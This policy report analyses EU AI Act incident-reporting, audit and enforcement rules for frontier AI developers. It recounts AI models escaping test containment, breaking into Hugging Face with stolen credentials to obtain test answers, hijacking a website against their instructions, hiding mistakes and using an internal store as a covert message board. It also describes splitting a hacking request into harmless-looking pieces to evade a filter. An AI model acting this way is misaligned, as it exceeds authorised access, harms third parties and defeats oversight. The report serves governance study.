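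### Updating the Model Report and the framework

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives these examples:

- one of the conditions under which the company said its case would fail has come about;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, or will;
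- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- better test methods or other developments suggest that the assessment was materially wrong.

The fourth example can apply to another company's model, so if one developer's model breaks out of a test, competitors with similar models may have grounds to reopen their own reports.

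If the company itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before it releases the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models on the market, it must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the report for a model if it will release a more capable one within a month, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk, or if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed.

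OpenAI's framework words the last exception differently. It requires no six-monthly update if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", and does not mention tendencies or tools. Under that wording, OpenAI could skip the scheduled update for a model that had become more inclined to deceive people but no more capable. It would still have to update the report if it realised that the change undermined its case for release.

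The safety framework has a longer cycle. The company must assess it every 12 months after a release, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that staff are following it. A serious incident or a near miss can be such a reason.

### A breach on 10 September

If a model contributes to a serious incident, the company must send the AI Office a first report within a few days, depending on the harm.

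| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting an incident runs from the day the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. A company that monitors its models poorly will therefore learn of an incident later and have a later deadline.

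Suppose the invented company that released its model on 1 June 2027 hears from a maker of hospital software on Friday 10 September. Criminals broke into the software maker's systems in August and copied patient records, and the evidence shows that they used the company's model. The first report is due by Wednesday 15 September, since the Code does not exclude weekends from this deadline. If the attack had also irreversibly disrupted a hospital's operations, the report would have been due by Sunday 12 September.

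In the first report, the company gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and the evidence of its role. It also explains its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The analysis of causes can come later. An interim report is due at least every four weeks, so the first is due by 13 October and the second by 10 November. If the company resolves the incident on 20 November, the final report is due 60 days later, on 19 January 2028. An incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks.

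The investigation should also change the assessment. Suppose the criminals had divided the attack into 30 harmless-looking requests, and the company's filter judged each one separately. In its Model Report, the company had written that its case for release depended on no one having found a reliable way past the model's refusals. That condition has now failed, so the company has to go through the full process again:

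1. It adds divided requests to its hospital scenario.
2. It tests the safeguards against them. The test team gets past the safeguards in 12 of 20 attempts, compared with one in 20 before release.
3. It judges the risk unacceptable and limits the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers.
4. It builds a filter that examines a customer's whole history, and has the team attack the safeguards again.
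5. It updates the Model Report and gives it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

The company also brings forward its framework assessment, which was due by 1 June 2028. It finds that the framework limited testers to single requests, and corrects this for all its models.

The process is weakest between the first report and the new assessment. The company has five days to report the breach but no fixed deadline for deciding whether the model is still safe enough to sell. Because it must restrict or withdraw the model once it finds the risk unacceptable, a reluctant company has a reason to delay that decision.

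### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in a restricted environment. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw, got around the limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which held data for the test. They also used stolen credentials and took the answers from a live database, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI made it public on 21 July.

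高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, although it could not enforce the Act against model providers until 2 August. However, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office.

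If the Code's five-day deadline applied, whether OpenAI complied depends on when it learned that its models were responsible and when it told the AI Office. The dispute over the blog post has not established either date.

Whether the deadline applied is also debatable. The Code sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or incident of an AI *system* that leads to certain harms, and that it leaves many of the terms vague. A cybersecurity breach is not itself one of those harms. An intrusion that exposes a few test answers might therefore meet the Code's description of a breach without being a serious incident under the Act.

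Two other cases show how uncertain the threshold is. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took control of a German website. The public heard about it in September, when the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has explained which duty OpenAI filed it under. The agents stole nothing and caused no demonstrated harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. The same month, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another event, the RubyGems incident (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

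The Commission has published a reporting template and said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This removes one reason not to report, but companies also need to know which events count as serious incidents. The Commission could help by explaining whether it expected a report in each of OpenAI's three cases.

OpenAI has partly filled the gap itself. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents and released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for investigating and publishing such behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that models had hidden mistakes, searched for leaked access keys, uploaded files to public websites and used an internal software store as a message board. Under the new procedure, any employee can flag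 a case. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases will take longer.

These promises allow more time than the Code's deadline for cyberattacks, but they cover behaviour that has harmed nobody, which the Code mostly treats as background information. The six cases also suggest that detection is slow. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that case.

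### Two pauses and a shelved model

In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) of its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. Campus Technology reported on 26 August that smaller training runs had resumed but the largest planned run was still on hold.

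The Code requires a company to pause if it can no longer judge the risks of further development acceptable. It is unclear whether OpenAI had reached that point or paused as a precaution. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, but if it found the risks unacceptable, it must reassess them before resuming.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, after further tests, it believed Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. It had earlier thought only that the model might reach that level. With suitable tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards, as it should when new evidence raises a model's rating. Under the Code, the evidence and the decision would belong in Astra's Model Report.

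The second pause followed another containment failure. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. If no harm resulted, the Code would treat this as at most a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can require a company to reassess its framework or update the report on a similar model, but it does not by itself require a report to the AI Office within days.

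During this pause, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

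The Code requires OpenAI to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back if the model's risks are unacceptable. But a company owes a Model Report only when it places a model on the market, so the AI Office has no automatic right to one for a model that fails. Officials may therefore see detailed evidence about the models that passed and little about those that failed, although the failures would help them judge whether a company's tests can find problems. It is also unclear whether OpenAI continued to use GPT-6.1 Astra internally, where the Code's rule on acceptable risk also applies.

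On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued for a stricter rule that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable. Nuclear power and aviation use safety cases, but OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI and calls them an aspiration for now.

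OpenAI says that by November it had introduced safety cases and a review at each move from research to staff use and from staff use to public release. Training now takes place without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

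These reviews come earlier than the Code's full assessment, which is required only before a model goes on the market. OpenAI now has to make a case before its own staff use the model. The rapid stop also suits the speed at which agents act better than any reporting deadline could. The weakness is that OpenAI chose these rules itself and can change them. It remains to be seen how often reviews will stop a model and who can overrule them.

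Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the incidents the company disclosed in September happened because its security controls were insufficient and capabilities had grown faster than it expected. The second explanation is a reason to take the Code's forecasts of risk tiers seriously. If a model reaches a tier sooner than forecast, the company should build safeguards earlier next time.

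### Models inside the company before release

Developers can use their most capable models long before selling them, to write code, run experiments and test other models. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research model it never released. Whether EU law covers such a model is disputed.

On a narrow reading of the AI Act, the risk management process mostly does not keep pace with the models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duties in Article 55 begin at that point. cep applies this reading to the Hugging Face case, where the affected model was unreleased and the test was internal. Lawyers make the same argument in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

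On the broad reading, the duties begin earlier. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and an assessment at release would come too late to prevent an escape during training. The Code (Samwald et al.) supports this reading. It includes development before release in a model's life cycle, requires signatories to track serious incidents throughout that cycle, and defines "use" to include the company's own use.

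Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The case for reporting is stronger because the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship. A company has duties under Article 55 for a model it already sells, and the exemption covers only activity before a model goes on the market. OpenAI would have had a stronger defence if the research model had acted alone.

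Recital 97 of the Act also supports the broad reading. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the model is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital does not settle the dispute, because a recital cannot override an article, and the word "relevant" leaves open which obligations apply before release.

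The broad reading serves the law's purpose better, because an unreleased model can attack a hospital as easily as a released one. But the narrow reading is closer to the wording of Article 2(8), and a company facing a large fine would surely rely on it. The Code can commit its signatories to more than the Act requires, but it cannot extend the Act.

Despite the uncertainty, the Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Constantin. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It is asking developers of the most advanced models, among other things, whether they run those models in environments the models cannot break out of. These requests do not settle whether the Act covers such escapes, which Euronews' *EU’s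 AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats as an open question.

American law has a similar gap. LawAI, a legal research institute, finds it "far from clear" that the Hugging Face breach triggered mandatory reporting in the United States. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. California does, however, receive regular summaries of companies' assessments of internal use.

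Company frameworks do not reliably fill the gap either. OpenAI applies the risk process in its public framework to released models, but to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A clearer rule would require a company to complete the full assessment and report to the AI Office before it first uses a model extensively in-house. The company would still have to update the report before release, but officials would learn about the most capable models earlier.

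### What incident data would show

The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of whether these processes work, because a company that looks harder finds more incidents. Suppose a developer has 20 incidents in one year and notices 30% of them, so it reports six. The next year it has 12 and notices 75%, so it reports nine. Reported incidents rose by 50%, although actual incidents fell by 40%.

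Public databases also distort the record because they mostly contain events that someone has made public. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is an entry in one such database. If a model left messages in a company's internal software store, the incident would not appear there unless the company disclosed it. Mandatory reports could eventually provide a better record, but few exist so far. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

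A company can estimate how many incidents its monitors miss by staging some. If security staff secretly arrange 40 forbidden actions and the monitors catch 30, the detection rate for that kind of action is about 75%. Regulators would also need to know how much work the models did, because six incidents in a million hours of agents' work is a worse record than 12 in ten million.

Companies could also report how long each incident took to discover, how long it then took to contain, and who noticed it first. If a company's risk management were improving, it would discover more of its incidents itself, within hours instead of months, and more of them would be near misses.

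Finally, each incident should count as a test of the earlier assessment. If criminals got past the invented company's new filter in 2028 by splitting up their requests again, the company's response to the September breach would have failed. If most of a year's incidents matched no scenario in a company's Model Reports, its assessments would be lagging behind its models, even if it reported the incidents promptly.

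## Whether certificates, audits and official checks show that the system works

A record of incidents good enough to judge companies by will take years to build. Until then, customers and regulators mostly rely on certification bodies to examine companies' management systems, outside evaluators to test models, and officials to ask for documents. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these checks makes general-purpose AI safer. In other industries, where researchers have studied the effects of similar checks, certificates seem to help somewhat, and the benefit of random inspections is clearer.

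### What certificates and inspections did elsewhere

In 2010 David Levine and Michael Toffel published a study comparing nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some with ISO 9001 certificates and similar ones without. The certified companies were much more likely to stay in business, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so these results are a reason to doubt that orderly management will make AI models safer as a by-product.

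OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard since replaced by ISO 45001, is a better comparison because it targets the harm in question. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel linked certifiers' records to injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and compared certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones. The certified workplaces were safer even before certification, which explains part of the difference. But certification was also followed by about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than the comparison group would suggest.

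That is a substantial effect if certification caused it. But the researchers could not assign certificates at random, so the cause may be something else, such as a better safety manager hired in the same year the company sought certification.

Averages also hide companies that obtain the certificate and then neglect the standard. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann studied this in 2011 among American facilities certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Some did not follow the standard consistently in their daily work, and these had worse environmental performance than those that followed it closely.

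The evidence for official inspections is stronger. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, so Levine, Toffel and Johnson could compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it did not choose. In their 2012 study, inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. The fall in injury rates is smaller than the one for OHSAS 18001, but it is much more likely to have been caused by the inspections. The inspectors could also order changes and impose fines, which a certification body cannot do.

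### The breast implants with a certified quality system

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. EU law required an outside body to approve its quality system, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland did so from 1997. For most of the 2000s, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approved documents. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

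TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Before the auditors arrived, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone they used in place of the approved gel. The auditors never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records, which would have shown that it was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French officials discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010, after surgeons had reported a growing number of ruptures.

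The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier in TÜV Rheinland's position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. It had to do more only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and a Paris appeal court decided in 2021 that it had. EU law on medical devices now requires certifiers to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

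### What carries over to AI

An AI company could commit a fraud much like PIP's by testing one version of a model and selling another. An auditor who read only the test procedure would not notice. A better check would compare digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Records of computing time could serve the same purpose as PIP's silicone invoices. If a company claims to have spent three weeks testing a model, the records should show that it used chips to do so.

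Aravind and Christmann's finding probably applies to AI providers too, since they can write a good procedure and then ignore it as easily as other companies can. The invented company had an adequate rule, but its engineer still forgot the hacking test.

The size of the effects found in factories does not apply to AI. Factory injuries are common, employers know most of their causes, and inspectors can recognise a safe machine. The gravest harms from AI may be rare or may not have happened yet, and experts still disagree about how to test for them. An injured worker also costs the employer money, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall on people who have no dealings with the provider.

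Another difference is how quickly providers release new models. At OpenAI's release rate in mid-2026, a three-year certificate would span more than 20 major releases. Yearly return visits help, but several new models could still appear between them.

### Which providers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Several providers of general-purpose models have announced certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

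| Company | First announced | What the company said it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | November 2024 | The cloud services Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Anthropic's AI management system |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and later Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| IBM | 2025 | The AI management system for the Granite models |

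Amazon's certificate shows why scope matters. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several companies, including Anthropic, so its certificate mainly concerns how Amazon runs the service and is not evidence of how Anthropic trained Claude. IBM's certificate is more closely related to the development of particular models, but auditors of a management system do not repeat the tests on those models.

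No published study appears to link these certificates to safer models. The standard is only three years old, few companies train frontier models, and there is no agreed measure of model safety. Anthropic had been certified for about a year and a half when its models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. These incidents show that certification does not guarantee safety, but not whether Anthropic would have had more of them without it.

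Signatories of the Code can make some use of the certificates. Samwald and colleagues accept in their recitals that a company may be able to rely on international standards, but only to the extent that these overlap with the safety chapter. A certificate might therefore support a company's claim that it controls its documents and reviews its processes, but it would not help show that a model cannot carry out a large cyberattack.

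### Evaluators from outside the company

An external evaluator tests the model itself, which makes up for the main weakness of a certificate. The Code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to their own tests. This does not apply if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its Model Report why no external evaluator took part.

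The second exception is understandable, because few organisations can test a frontier model for its ability to help build a biological weapon. But it could also become a loophole, because a company that offers poor terms or very little time may find that nobody qualified applies. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the public call as well as the explanation.

The evaluators must have enough access, information, time and other resources to do the work. Their access can include the model's written reasoning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. They also need expertise in the risk and in testing models, good security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. The company chooses the evaluators, and the Code does not oblige it to follow their advice, so it can decide that a risk is acceptable even if an evaluator reports that the model is dangerous.

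In autumn 2026, two developers went further and let outsiders work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

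OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Employees can notice things that a visiting tester would never ask about, such as a test that staff quietly dropped. PIP could hide its silicone on the few days a year when auditors visited, but it would have had trouble hiding it from the people who worked there every day.

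Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, which somewhat overstates the staff's independence. A bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank cannot replace or dismiss the examiner. Embedded assessors depend on the company's consent, so a company that disliked their conclusions could presumably let the agreement lapse. Redacting their published reports is reasonable if it removes instructions for an attack or details of unreleased products, but readers have to trust that nothing else was removed. A simple remedy would be to give the AI Office the unredacted version.

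### Should independent audits be compulsory?

An auditor, unlike an evaluator, checks the company's claims about its process against records, interviews and some tests of her own. Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires general-purpose AI providers to hire an independent auditor for their whole risk process.

The case for a requirement begins with the complaint in the November 2026 open letter that companies mostly report on themselves. According to Uuk, the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about training computation as well as test results. As an example of what self-review can miss, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that OpenAI staff noticed unusual communications by models during tests in May 2026 but let the training continue. If that is right, an auditor with access to the logs could have reported them two months before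 the intrusion at Hugging Face.

EU law is also inconsistent about audits. The Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of ChatGPT, but EU law does not require one for the OpenAI models behind it.

Opponents of compulsory audits make a serious argument that the criteria are too vague. A financial auditor applies detailed accounting rules, but an auditor of a safety framework would often have to decide what "appropriate" means. Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same safety margin. A favourable opinion might then reassure the public without much reason, as TÜV Rheinland's approval did.

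They can also point to a shortage of qualified people. METR is on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. If a law suddenly required audits of every frontier developer, large accounting firms would probably fill the gap with staff who know how to check documents but not how to test models. Giving outsiders access to weights and security plans also adds risk, since a thief could target them instead of the developer.

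The objection about criteria is much weaker for audits that check facts, such as whether a test took place, whether the tested model is the one on sale, or whether the chief executive saw an unfavourable result. Legislators could require these audits now and leave judgements about risk to evaluators and the AI Office until the methods improve.

Auditors also depend on their clients for work, which is a problem. The best evidence comes from Gujarat in India, where factories have to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories there and published the results in 2013. Under the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it.

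For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment shows that when companies pick and pay their own auditors, as they usually do, the reports can be nearly worthless, and that fairly cheap changes can fix this. A pollution reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI model's dangerous abilities, but an AI audit law should still copy those changes. The AI Office could assign auditors from an approved list, collect the fees from developers and have someone else repeat part of each audit.

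The auditor must also choose her own sample. Suppose a company has 200 records of safety tests, ten of which describe tests that never took place. An auditor who examines 20 records at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the company chooses the 20 records for her, the chance may be close to zero.

Huxiu lists yearly third-party audits among the ways American state laws have started to regulate the development of models before release, although California's law does not require them. The most useful information in the first of these audits will be how the auditors were chosen and how often they disagreed with the company.

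### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has something that no certifier or evaluator has, which is the power to compel. 高 lists the relevant articles of the AI Act:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain the access it needs for this.
- Article 93 lets it order corrective measures, including the model's withdrawal from the market.
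- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of a year's sales.

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office and a provider discuss the provider's practices, "a first tool of choice". It intends to use its formal powers, including fines, where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue makes sense when both sides are still learning how to assess these models, but it takes place in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials made a developer improve a weak test or accepted the test as it was.

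The office also relies on tips. Besides its whistleblower tool, it has opened a complaint tool for the public and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The channel may prove especially useful because a firm that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model, for example, has its own reasons to complain if the model's documentation is wrong, and may notice the error before any official does.

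The main constraint is staff. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit, which is fewer than three per provider if 15 providers have models with systemic risk. By comparison, METR alone has six people inside Anthropic. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain is not neutral, since it also helped write the open letter calling for stricter enforcement.

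### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Huxiu gives 29 August, and Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) is dated 1 September. Both dates are too late for the first requests, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that they went out that week.

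The requests covered two subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety and security:

- how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

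More than 30 developers received questions about copyright. They had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Huxiu conflates copyright with systemic risk and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about systemic risk, which makes the safety inquiry look much broader than it was.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. A company that received no questions about safety may therefore have satisfied officials earlier, or officials may not have questioned it yet.

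The questions about outside evaluators were a good choice because a company can describe its own tests in flattering terms, but it is harder to make an outside evaluation sound thorough if the evaluator had two days and no access to the model's reasoning. The answers are not public, so outsiders cannot judge them.

Companies must answer the Commission's requests. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine for not responding. The Commission can therefore fine a company without first proving that its model is unsafe.

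In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the summer's intrusions, according to the news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (9 October 2026). In November it asked how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google had disclosed a similar case in September, in which one of its Gemini models entered the systems of three companies during a security test. Reports of the October requests mention only OpenAI and Anthropic.

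*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The first proceedings would probably have to deal with the disputed exemption for research before release. If a court agreed with the companies on that point, the AI Office would have used its scarce staff on a case from which the public learned little about whether the companies' risk management works.

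So far, the Commission has asked questions but has not announced a finding, an order or a fine against any model provider. Four months is a short time for a new regulator. The requests may already have led companies to improve their security, but there is no public evidence of this yet.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Comparing developers with and without certificates will not reveal much, because there are too few developers. Suppose eight frontier developers have independent audits and seven do not, and that audits cut each developer's yearly chance of a serious incident from 40% to 20%. On average, 1.6 audited developers and 2.8 unaudited ones would have a serious incident in a given year. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and it would take many years to tell.

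There are far more individual test results than developers, which leaves enough to sample. The AI Office could draw 50 results at random from a year's Model Reports and have an independent team repeat the tests. If ten were materially worse than the company reported, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. If compulsory audits then began and only two of the next 50 were materially worse, chance would be unlikely to explain the drop.

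Regulators could then copy the Californian and Indian studies. Each year they would select some releases at random for a full audit by an assigned auditor, and repeat the same number of tests on those releases as on the rest. Companies would not know in advance which releases would be selected, so they might improve all of them, and the comparison would then tend to understate the benefit of audits.

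Certificates need a different test, which researchers could run on the many smaller companies that build products on general-purpose models. Hundreds of these companies could obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certificates at different times over the next few years. Researchers could compare their security breaches, confirmed complaints and product withdrawals before and after certification with those of similar companies still waiting for an audit. A fall of 20%, as with OHSAS 18001, would be a good reason to take the certificate seriously for ordinary harms. It would still provide little evidence about catastrophic misuse of a frontier model, for which the repeated tests would be better evidence.
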